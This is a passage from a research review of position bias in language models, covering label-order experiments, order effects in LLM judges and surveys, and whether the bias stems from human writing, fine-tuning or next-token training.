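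The preference for the first candidate depended heavily on the labels. It was 53.6% with letters and 73.4% with symbols. GPT-4's preference for one symbol over the other was small: it chose % over * 54.2% of the time. Because the design is balanced, these averages are enough to work out approximate rates for each combination, ignoring the few prompts that GPT-4 failed to complete:

| Candidate's label | Listed first | Listed second |
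|---|---|---|
| B | 78% | 71% |
| C | 29% | 22% |
| % | 78% | 31% |
| * | 69% | 22% |

With letters as labels, the candidate labelled B usually won wherever it stood. The position effect was about 7 points and the label effect about 49. With symbols, the first candidate usually won, and the position effect was about 47 points and the label effect about 8. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relies more on order when the labels are weaker cues.

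If so, removing letters may strengthen a position preference as well as uncover one that was already there. This did not happen with gpt-3.5-turbo in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, where little bias remained without letters, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

GPT-4 favoured the first candidate under both framings, picking it 70.4% of the time when asked which set was closer to the reference set and 56.4% of the time when asked which was farther away. This helps rule out the explanation that GPT-4 simply judged the first candidate to be more similar because it stood next to the reference set. If that were the only effect, GPT-4 should have picked the first candidate less than half the time when asked which set was farther away. If the two effects simply add up, a preference for choosing the first candidate raised its share by about 13 points under either question,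 while a tendency to judge it closer raised its share by 7 points under the "closer" question and lowered it by the same amount under the "farther" question.

The bias was strongest with the most ordinary prompt, where the sets were listed as A, B, C and the question was whether B or C was closer to A. GPT-4 chose B 91.7% of the time. Asking for an explanation reduced how often it chose the first candidate from 67.9% to 58.3%. In a second study, which used single words instead of sets, GPT-4 chose the first candidate 64.3% of the time, and telling it that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

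Llama 3.1 and GPT-3 had the same two biases in different proportions. Llama 3.1 chose the first candidate 58.1% of the time and B over C 76.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 64.1% for GPT-3. With lettered options, GPT-4 chose the first candidate about half the time on average, so the paper doesn't support the claim in Columbia Business School's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), that such tools "overwhelmingly favor the first option" however the prompt is written.

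These results make Morita's objection serious, because they show that familiar labels can account for most of an apparent preference for the first option. They also show that GPT-4 preferred the first position itself when the labels were unfamiliar. Neither finding shows how much of ChatGPT's preference for early items in a list of 42 numbered labels came from the numbers.

### A protocol for a sound test

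An experiment that could answer this for long label lists would need five things.

1. Independent numbering. The researcher shuffles the names, the places and the numbers separately, then counts choices by place and by number. Some prompts should have unfamiliar symbols or none, to show whether place matters more when the labels are weaker cues.

2. A same-order repeat. The researcher sends each prompt twice with nothing changed, and compares the changes that occur anyway with those that follow a shuffle. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found that reversing the labels changed 8.5% of GPT-5.4's answers, and attributed all of these changes to order because the model always took its most probable token. If 2 or 3% of the answers would have changed anyway, that overstates the effect of order.

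3. A chance baseline that allows for the model's habits. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 29.2% of four-option questions correctly without seeing them, which looks better than the 25% expected from guessing. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Moving the correct answer through all four places avoids the problem, because the four accuracies of a model that ignores content must add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's added up to 142.7%, so it was using the content of the options as well as favouring the last one.

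4. Cases with no right answer alongside cases with one. Equally good options, like the random sets that Brucks and Toubia used, show a preference most clearly because nothing competes with it. Cases with a right answer show whether the preference is strong enough to cause mistakes. Analysing them separately keeps the strength of the bias apart from the difficulty of the task.

5. Choice probabilities as well as written answers. A change of place might lower the probability of an option from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the answer, and only the probabilities would reveal it. They are not enough alone, because researchers usually read them from the first token, and chat models often give more nuanced replies than a single letter, as *Look at the Text* (2024) points out. If a developer does not release probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers from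 gpt-3.5-turbo for this purpose.

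## Results in other models, lists and tasks

Since 2023, researchers have found a preference for early items in many other models. They have also found models that prefer the middle or the end of a list, and some whose preference reverses from one task to another.

### Picking three items from a list

Wang and colleagues' tasks had right answers, so ChatGPT's knowledge and its bias both affected its choices. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, used a task with no right answer. They listed between 5 and 26 letters or numbers in random order and asked a model to select three. They marked each item with a dash instead of a number, so a preference for low label numbers could not affect the result.

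They tested gpt-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's claude-instant-1.2, with 1,000 trials per condition, and counted how often the model returned exactly the first three items in their original order. With a list of 10, a model choosing at random would do this with a probability of

1/10 × 1/9 × 1/8 = 1/720 ≈ 0.14%

or once or twice in 1,000 trials. A model with no preference for early items might still write its choices down in list order, which would raise the rate to 1 in 120, or 0.8%.

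gpt-3.5-turbo returned the first three far more often than chance predicts, and more often than claude-instant-1.2 at every list length. Its rate fell as the temperature rose. List length had only a minor effect on the rate. But random choice would produce the first three 260 times less often with 26 items than with 5, so relative to chance the bias was much stronger in long lists.

claude-instant-1.2 rarely returned the first three, but it had other biases. In short lists it avoided the first item and favoured the third, and in long lists it almost never chose certain letters. So a low score on this measure doesn't mean that a model ignores position.

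Both models also returned the first three items much more often when the researchers asked for the choice in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Asking for the choice first and converting it to JSON in a separate request cut gpt-3.5-turbo's rate by 37% to 81%. Eicher and Irgolič compare this effect to people falling back on biases when a task demands more effort. A simpler explanation may be that the one-step prompt, which repeated all the candidates inside a formal specification of the answer, encouraged the model to copy from the top.

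### Thirteen models on long label lists

Guo and Vosoughi repeated the label shuffling with 13 models, using 3,000 cases from each of five of the datasets that Wang and colleagues had used. They recorded a preference for the first, middle or last third of the list when that third received more than 40% of the choices, compared with 33% under an even spread. They also measured the size of the effect with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same measure as the LOI. The table gives the size of the effect and the favoured third for seven of the models.

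| Model | Banking77 | MASSIVE | GoEmotions | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B | 0.32, first | 0.59, first | 0.70, first | 0.66, first |
| T5 11B | 0.17, none | 0.18, first | 0.55, first | 0.29, first |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.13, none | 0.17, last | 0.09, none | 0.35, first |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.44, first | 0.57, first | 0.50, first | 0.56, first |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.16, middle | 0.18, first | 0.25, middle | 0.36, first |
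| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.07, none | 0.10, none | 0.16, none | 0.16, first |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.05, none | 0.04, none | 0.06, none | 0.07, none |

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are a historical record. The comparisons between them are still informative, though.

Primacy bias was the most common result, appearing in about 40 of the 65 combinations of model and label dataset. Guo and Vosoughi report 73 out of 104, but their total includes 39 cases in which models summarised a set of news articles rather than choosing among alternatives. For those cases, they measured how closely the summary matched each article. GPT-4 never crossed the 40% threshold when choosing labels.

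T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, which process the input without a causal mask. T5 3B still favoured the first third of the list on every dataset, and Guo and Vosoughi found no significant difference between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models in how often position effects appeared. So a model can favour early labels even when it processes the list without a causal mask.

The bias towards early items fell with model size on all five datasets, both from Llama 2 7B to 13B to 70B and from T5 3B to 11B. But in Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, the larger model had the stronger bias on TACRED.

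When they published the work in 2025, Guo and Vosoughi added that more accurate models tended to have weaker position effects, and that they saw no other clear relationship with the type of task. As with Wang and colleagues' LOI, a larger model might therefore score lower on position effects only because it is unsure less often.

### Telling the model to look elsewhere

Guo and Vosoughi also wrote six instructions to counteract the bias: two to focus on the last third of the list, two to focus on the middle third, and two to focus on all parts evenly. The six instructions, 13 models and five label datasets make 390 combinations. The favoured part of the list changed in only 63 of them, and 25 of those changes did not follow the instruction. For example, one instruction to focus on the last third of the emotion labels made Flan-T5 11B choose more from the middle. Where the favoured part stayed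 the same, the size of the effect usually changed little.

Asking the model to give an explanation covering every option before it answered worked better, but not reliably. This reduced the effect for Llama 2 7B on all five datasets and increased it for Llama 2 13B on all five. On Banking77, the unevenness score for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rose from 0.07 to about 0.15. Wang and colleagues had found almost no change from chain-of-thought prompting. Their prompt did not require the model to consider every label, which may explain part of the difference.

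### Order within a description

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment on impressions of personality. He generated 200 pairs of job candidates. Both descriptions in a pair used the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one listed the positive ones first and the other listed the negative ones first. He first asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which candidate to interview, then had them rate each candidate separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

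| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the positive-first candidate | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the negative-first candidate | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Rated the positive-first candidate higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rated the negative-first candidate higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Gave both the same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

Claude refused to choose in all 200 pairs, pointing out that the candidates had the same characteristics. When the models rated candidates separately and the ratings differed, all three usually gave the higher rating to the candidate whose negative adjectives came first. This is the reverse of what Asch found in people. The separate ratings also match his experiment more closely, because each of his groups heard only one order.

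GPT-4o reversed its preference between the two tasks, so neither result shows a fixed preference for early or late words. The experiment also concerns the order of words inside a description. Hämäläinen randomised which candidate came first in the prompt but did not report how often the models chose the first one, so the study does not measure primacy bias.

### Recall without meaning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed meaning by using strings of random tokens. One token appeared several times in each string and again at the end. Language models tend to continue such a string with one of the tokens that followed the repeated token earlier. The researchers measured the probability of each of those tokens, averaging over about 5,000 strings so that only position could make a difference.

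They tested four transformers and three recurrent models, which keep a running summary of fixed size as they read. All seven gave extra probability to the earlier followers, but which ones they favoured varied:

- Mistral favoured late ones.
- Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model, favoured early ones.
- Gemma 2 favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many.
- RecurrentGemma favoured both ends.

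No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the recurrent models. The results show that models can favour one end of the input even when the prompt contains no meaningful text, and that models of the same general design can favour opposite ends. The results are about recall, so they don't show that Falcon-Mamba would favour Label 1 in a bank's list.

### Newer models as judges

Most recent measurements come from pairwise judging, a method developers widely use to compare models, in which one model decides which of two answers is better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chat answers. It showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

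The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, all among the newest models at the time. The smallest gap was 0.2 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest was 19.2, for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those results may not hold for normal use. They also reported only the size of each gap, not whether the judge favoured the first answer or the second.

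Other tests do show which position models favour, and it varies. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite preference when models compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one.

The same model can favour the first item in one experiment and the second in another. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini chose the summary in second place under both orders 273 times and the one in first place 27 times. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The direction of the bias must therefore depend on the task or the prompt as well as on the model.

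Strong models can still have a substantial bias on difficult material. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to pick which of two formal mathematical proofs was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. Most models in that test favoured the first proof, but GPT-4o favoured the second.

### Near-ties

The best predictor of a strong bias is how similar the options are. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models recommend one of two products to a shopper. When the products were identical and cost the same, every model chose the first almost every time. The researchers then raised the first product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For the models that were highly sensitive to price, the increase was at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. It was 14.0%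 for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon's Nova Micro.

In the main trials, one product usually carried a claim such as "Recommended by audio experts." GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of these trials, and about 65% of the time when the claim had little influence. The models had to answer "Left" or "Right", so a preference for the word "Left" may explain some of this tendency.

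*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) shows that a position bias may be harmful even if it appears only in near-ties, because it can override a small preference for one option. Suppose a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the first option, so it looks indifferent between A and B. If a random number between −0.4 and 0.4 is then added to the first option's value, the model chooses A 62.5% of the time when A is first, but B 87.5% of the time when B is first. The difference between these rates shows that the model values B more, and that position was overriding this preference at temperature 0.

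Yin and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the colours into four levels of quality and compared colours within each level. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations of model and level showed a statistically significant preference for one colour over another. So in most cases the effect of position was not limited to exact ties.

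They also found that the direction of the bias depended on the quality of the options. The models favoured the first colour when both were good and the second when both were poor. The same happened with résumés, although the level of quality at which the preference switched varied between models. If an experiment pools good and poor options, strong opposite biases could therefore cancel out and leave little overall bias.

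The wording of the options matters too. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the prompt. Moving a document from second to first multiplied the odds that the model chose its word by 1.4 to 5.9, depending on the version. The effect was larger when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word. Describing one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent update mattered about four times as much as their order.

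### Difficulty, list length and scale

Difficulty probably matters because it makes the model rate the options almost equally. Norman and colleagues compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers and are generally harder. The median share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. But the share fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed best with JudgeBench's correct answers. A model that can solve the problem may find it easier to pick a right answer than to choose between two decent chat replies, so difficulty has to be measured for each model.

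List length predicts the bias less well. Eicher and Irgolič's results show that a long list can make the bias more extreme relative to chance. Across tasks, though, most of Guo and Vosoughi's models had a smaller bias with Banking77's 77 labels than with TACRED's 42, and Yin and colleagues found an almost total position bias with only two options.

Small models tend to be more biased, though there are clear exceptions. In *PRIMEAPE*, the effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the larger GPT-5.4. Size also doesn't predict the direction of the bias.

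### Consequences for users

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models on pairs of résumés and found that all of them chose the stronger candidate more often when their résumé came second. Two of the models chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when their résumé came first.

A model update can shift sales from some sellers to others. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row of products to the top row. The timing of an offer can matter more than a seller's position in a list. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results. But across all the models tested, the first business to send an offer won 60 to 100%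 of the time, while the third almost never won. This may not be primacy bias, because an agent may accept a good offer without waiting for others.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. They recommend asking for every comparison in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, a user can count a tie or pass the case to a person. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the verdicts disagreed for between 24% and 53% of pairs, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

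Randomising the order and asking only once takes less computation. Each candidate has the same chance of a favourable place, but an individual applicant can still lose because of where the résumé appeared. A list of 42 labels has too many possible orders to try them all, but taking a majority vote over several shuffles would reduce the influence of any one order.

Guo and Vosoughi advise users to replace long lists with two-way choices where possible and to put crucial information at the start of the prompt. Later results suggest caution about both, because two-way choices also have a strong position bias and the start may be the wrong place for a model that favours the end.

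## The case that the bias comes from human writing

ChatGPT learned first from a large body of human writing and then from people's preferences, and it could have picked up human habits at either stage. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the second. They suggest that ChatGPT learned to understand prompts from data labelled by people who treated labels in different positions unequally. Training on human feedback makes a model better at following instructions, they write, but also risks passing on human biases.

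Morita agrees that language models probably inherited the bias, but he attributes it to human language data in general. He also warns that researchers who experiment on models trained on natural language risk confusing inherited biases with the models' own, so he trained his models on random integers.

Neither paper spells out how a model acquires a habit of human readers. The model could imitate people's choices, learn a true regularity in how people write, or learn the preferences of the people who help fine-tune it.

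### Imitation, regularity and preference data

The simplest way human writing could cause the bias is through imitation. If people tend to pick early items and their choices end up in text, a model that predicts that text well will reproduce the tendency, provided the text also contains the list in the order the person saw it. Forum threads where people answer a quiz meet this condition, but tables of survey results usually give only totals. Clicks on search results, the human example that Wang and colleagues mention, mostly stay in companies' logs.

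A model could also learn to favour early items from a real pattern in writing, even if the writers have no bias. Someone recommending restaurants may start with the best one, and someone listing the causes of a war may start with the most important. If the item that matters usually comes first, favouring early items is a sensible guess, and it becomes a mistake only when a researcher shuffles the list.

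Bayes' rule shows how such a regularity would affect a choice between two options:

odds for the first option = (how much better it fits the text) × (odds that the first option is right in lists like this)

Suppose the first of two options was right 60% of the time in the training text, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If both options fit equally well, the model should give the first a probability of 60%, and at temperature 0 it will choose the first every time. If the second fits three times as well, the odds for the first fall to 0.5 to 1, and the model will choose the second. Training favours learning this preference because predicting 60/40 gives an average loss of 0.673 per choice, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50/50.

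A modest regularity in human writing could make a model always choose the earlier item when two are tied, without affecting its choice when one is clearly better. Results for near-ties in newer models resemble this pattern, but they are weak evidence for the human-writing explanation because any small bias towards earlier items would have the same effect.

Preference data could teach a model to favour early labels only if raters favoured answers that name an early item in the prompt's list. They might do this if they skim 77 labels and accept the first plausible one. Favouring whichever answer appears first on the screen is a different habit. In the usual method, people compare two of the model's answers, and a second model learns from their verdicts to score each answer separately. If the screen order is random, that habit only adds noise, because the scoring model isn't given that order.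 People who write example answers for fine-tuning could also skim the list and choose the first plausible label.

### Whether people have the bias to pass on

Survey researchers have studied how the order of answer options affects people's choices since at least the 1940s. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, an interview survey of American adults. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. About two thirds of the people saw the standard order, and the rest saw it reversed. The six qualities that moved furthest all did better near the top:

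| Quality | Chosen when in the first three places | Chosen when in the last three places |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Is a good student | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 24.9% | 17.9% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 19.1% | 14.6% |

The average difference was 11.6 percentage points. People were not assigned to the two orders fully at random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because education was also related to which qualities people chose. The effect was stronger among people with less education and lower vocabulary scores.

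They give several reasons why people would favour the early items in a written list. The first items may set the standard by which people judge the rest. People may also think harder about the early items, because by the time they reach the later ones their minds are already occupied. And many people "satisfice", taking the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best. A printed ballot is also a written list, so by the same reasoning the candidates at the top would have an advantage.

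For lists read aloud, Krosnick and Alwin predicted that people would instead favour later options, because each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before and only the last is followed by a pause. Their own experiment used only printed cards, but Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues tested the prediction in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007), using 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each experiment offered two options and reversed their order for about half the people. On average, an option gained 2.19 points when it came last. The recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and a primacy effect in 1.8%.

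People therefore favour early items in written lists, which are the kind that most training text would contain. Their bias is milder than the one Wang and colleagues found in ChatGPT on TACRED. Averaged over the two orders in the General Social Survey, the first three of the 13 places received 32% of all choices and the last three received 20%. ChatGPT's choices on TACRED were probably about as uneven as if it had used only the first 13 of the 42 labels. The comparison is rough, because people had to choose three qualities each and many presumably had firm opinions.

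A difference in size between the human and model biases is also weak evidence that the model didn't inherit its bias from human writing. Wang and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, where the model always picks the answer it rates most likely. If it had copied even a slight human preference for early items, that preference would decide every tie. A difference in direction is harder to explain by temperature, because temperature 0 exaggerates a preference but doesn't reverse it.

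### Whether models answer surveys as people do

In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues were among the first to compare response biases in models and people directly. They altered survey questions in ways that sway people, such as changing the order of the answers, and checked whether models' answers shifted in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises their results for nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions. The models generally did not show the human pattern. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to changes that don't. If raters were passing on their own response biases, this training should have made the models more sensitive to the changes that sway people.

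In a later follow-up, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found a bias towards the last option in a list, although they had expected a primacy bias. They put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine instruction-tuned models, asking each version of each question 25 times. All nine models were more likely to choose an option when it moved from the start of the list to the end, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

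The paper describes the reversal in two ways. In its account of the method, the options are numbered from the top in both orders, so "Very important" changes from 1 to 5. In its worked example, every option keeps its number. A preference for high numbers could produce the result in the first version, but a preference for early positions would have pushed the answers the other way in either.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare this recency bias to the one people show in spoken surveys. The resemblance gives little support to the idea that models imitate people, because the models received written lists, where people favour early items. If a bias towards either end of a list counts as human-like, almost any position bias would fit the theory.

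*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found a similar lean in Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Reversing the answer scale shifted the model's average answers towards the later options by about 0.20 on a normalised scale. The paper notes that order effects in human surveys are generally modest. It attributes the effect in Phi-3-mini to the underlying model, because further training to represent particular groups of people didn't systematically change the effect. But the underlying model had already had instruction training, so the result doesn't show whether the bias began in pre-training.

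Models can also respond to order where people don't. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of about 600 people from an earlier study, using scenarios about professions that varied whether the man came first. Order had no significant effect on the people (effect size 0.002), but the effect size was 0.116 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.269 for GPT-4o. The study tested order within a scenario, not choice from a long list, but it is hard to see how the models could have copied the effect from people who did not show it. The models in Hämäläinen's test of Asch's adjectives also differed from people, as their separate ratings mostly reversed the human result.

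Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise a more basic doubt in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. The models' answers depended mainly on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers randomised the order to cancel these biases, the answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the model's size or training data. Real people's answers are not evenly spread, so these models had apparently not learned which answers people give. It therefore seems unlikely that they had learned the subtler effect of order on those answers.

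The bias appears under some of the same conditions in people and models. Krosnick and Alwin expected satisficing to favour early items most when the list is long and several options are almost equally suitable. Models are also most biased when options are nearly tied. In Raimondi and Gabbrielli's *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had a stronger primacy bias on a dataset with 150 labels than on one with 54. Larger models also tend to be less biased, as do better-educated people.

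These parallels make it more plausible that models inherited the bias from human writing, but the reasons people show it don't easily apply to models. People save effort by stopping at the first acceptable option, whereas a transformer processes the whole list before it begins to answer. People also showed almost no order effect when asked which three qualities were least important. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then respondents knew the list better and had fewer items left to choose from. But GPT-4 favoured the first candidate both when Brucks and Toubia asked which set was closer and when they asked which was farther away.

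Direct imitation therefore explains the original ChatGPT result better than it explains the later ones. It could explain a mild preference for early items in written lists, but not why nine models favour the last answer in a written survey.

### Where the best item stands in real text

The idea that models learned a true regularity is more flexible. Recommendations may begin with the best option, while arguments may end with the strongest point. A model that had learned both patterns could favour early items in one task and late items in another, as GPT-4o-mini does. But unless we know how often each pattern occurs, this explanation could be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

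Wang and colleagues, Morita, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli all discuss the role of human data, but none of them report how often the chosen item comes early in lists people write. Researchers could measure this by collecting lists whose outcome the text later reveals, such as exam questions with answer keys or product comparisons that end in a recommendation, and recording the position of the chosen item. They would need to separate lists in order of importance from alphabetical ones, and to repeat the count for the instruction data used in fine-tuning. Until such a count is available for the text a model learned from, the idea that writers tend to put the chosen item early is a reasonable guess.

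Raimondi and Gabbrielli show that favouring early items would improve accuracy if lists were in order of relevance. They took the 150 intent labels in the CLINC dataset and sorted them by similarity to the user's request, with the closest first. They measured similarity using the model's own vectors for the words, so they didn't need to know the correct answer. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, sorting put the correct label in the first ten places for 34% of the requests, compared with 6.7% by chance, and accuracy rose from 37% to 49%. All eight models they tested on CLINC improved.

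Favouring the top of a list can thus be useful when the closest labels come first. But the Llama 2 models also improved when the closest labels came last, so some of the improvement may have had another cause. The researchers also created the pattern themselves, so the experiment cannot show that the models had met it in their training text.

If models had learned a flexible rule about how writers order their lists, they should rely on it less when told that a particular order is random. Brucks and Toubia tried this with GPT-4, and it made almost no difference. GPT-4 may instead have learned a rigid habit from human writing. That would still explain the bias, but no longer as a reasonable inference, which was part of the explanation's appeal.

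If the bias comes from human writing, models trained on the same text should also share preferences. The Llama models that Zheng and colleagues tested had no common favourite letter. This is only weak evidence against a strong regularity in the text, because the result concerns letters more than positions, and models of different sizes may learn different amounts from the same text.

### Whether fine-tuning adds the bias

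If human preferences or example answers were the source, a model should have little bias before fine-tuning and more afterwards. Raimondi and Gabbrielli tested this directly for list order. They compared the base versions of four models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions that had also been trained on instructions or human feedback. For each version, they moved the correct label through every position in the list and recorded how accuracy changed.

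They report that the fine-tuned versions had a stronger primacy bias, and suggest that fine-tuning had exposed them to repetitive human patterns. Their figures for CLINC are less consistent. The table compares accuracy with the labels in their original order and accuracy with the correct label always first:

| Model | Base version | Gain | Fine-tuned version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% → 26% | 23 points | 12% → 51% | 39 points |
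| Llama 2 13B | 8% → 46% | 38 points | 2% → 18% | 16 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% → 36% | 16 points | 37% → 63% | 26 points |
| Mistral 7B | 41% → 77% | 36 points | 39% → 68% | 29 points |

The gain from putting the correct label first grew after fine-tuning in two models and shrank in the other two. Raimondi and Gabbrielli base their conclusion on accuracy curves across all positions, which contain more information than these two points. But if fine-tuning amplifies the bias in general, it should also have increased the first-position gain in the other two models.

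Differences in ability also complicate the comparison. A base model isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may continue the prompt with something other than a label. Its answer would then be wrong wherever the correct label was in the list, so its accuracy would be flat across positions and it would appear unbiased. A better measure would take only the replies that named a wrong label and count how often each version chose the first one in the list.

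Before any fine-tuning, all four base models did much better when the correct label came first, with Mistral 7B gaining 36 points. Human ratings cannot have caused that gain, so preference data can at most strengthen or weaken an existing bias. Raimondi and Gabbrielli did not examine the fine-tuning data, and their set of models mixes different kinds of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether example answers or human ratings caused the changes after fine-tuning.

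A more controlled experiment also points to pre-training, though the biases it tested concern how people reason and decide, not the order of items in a list. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as framing, anchoring and loss aversion. For each one, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1.

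The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each collection had originally been used to fine-tune one of the models. In what they call cross-tuning, they trained both models on both collections, repeating each combination with three random seeds. Models trained on the same collection should have similar bias scores if the biases come mainly from instruction data, while models with the same base should have similar scores if the biases come mainly from pre-training.

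The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured how well each way of grouping the models fitted the models' scores. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. All three values are low, so even models with the same base differed considerably. In a more detailed analysis of individual scenarios, instruction data also had a small but statistically significant effect.

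Their results also suggest how fine-tuning could strengthen a bias that it didn't create. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. Pre-training seems to have left a tendency that showed only after the models had learned to follow instructions. Something similar could happen with list order, which would fit the two models in which Raimondi and Gabbrielli's gain grew.

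But a bias that begins in pre-training need not come from the text. T5 and OLMo learned from different collections of writing and have different architectures, so grouping them by base model does not separate the two influences. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Both use a causal mask, so the mask is unlikely to explain the differences between them, but they still differ in more than their training text. Itzhak and colleagues considered isolating the effect of the writing by pre-training one model on several collections of text, but rejected this as too costly for models of this size.

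## The case that next-token training produces it

The bias could also come from the pre-training task itself. If learning to predict each token from the ones before it makes a model depend on early material, the model would favour early items even if people wrote all their lists in random order.

### Marks of the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Embers of autoregression*. They argue that a language model shows traces of the problem it was trained to solve, even when people use it for something else. The training task, the training text and the architecture define that problem. They compare the model to the human body, whose basic plan evolved for walking on four legs and which is prone to back pain now that people walk upright.

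From this they predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested five models on 11 tasks. GPT-4 put a reversed sequence of words back in order 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time for likely sentences and 13% of the time for unlikely ones.

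These experiments vary the probability of the text and do not test the position of an item in a list. Their closest link to the 2023 label lists is that both involve numbers. In one example, GPT-4 got a counting question wrong when the answer was 29, which is much rarer in text than 30. By the same reasoning, a model should produce "Label 1" more readily than "Label 67", which is the token bias Morita suspected.

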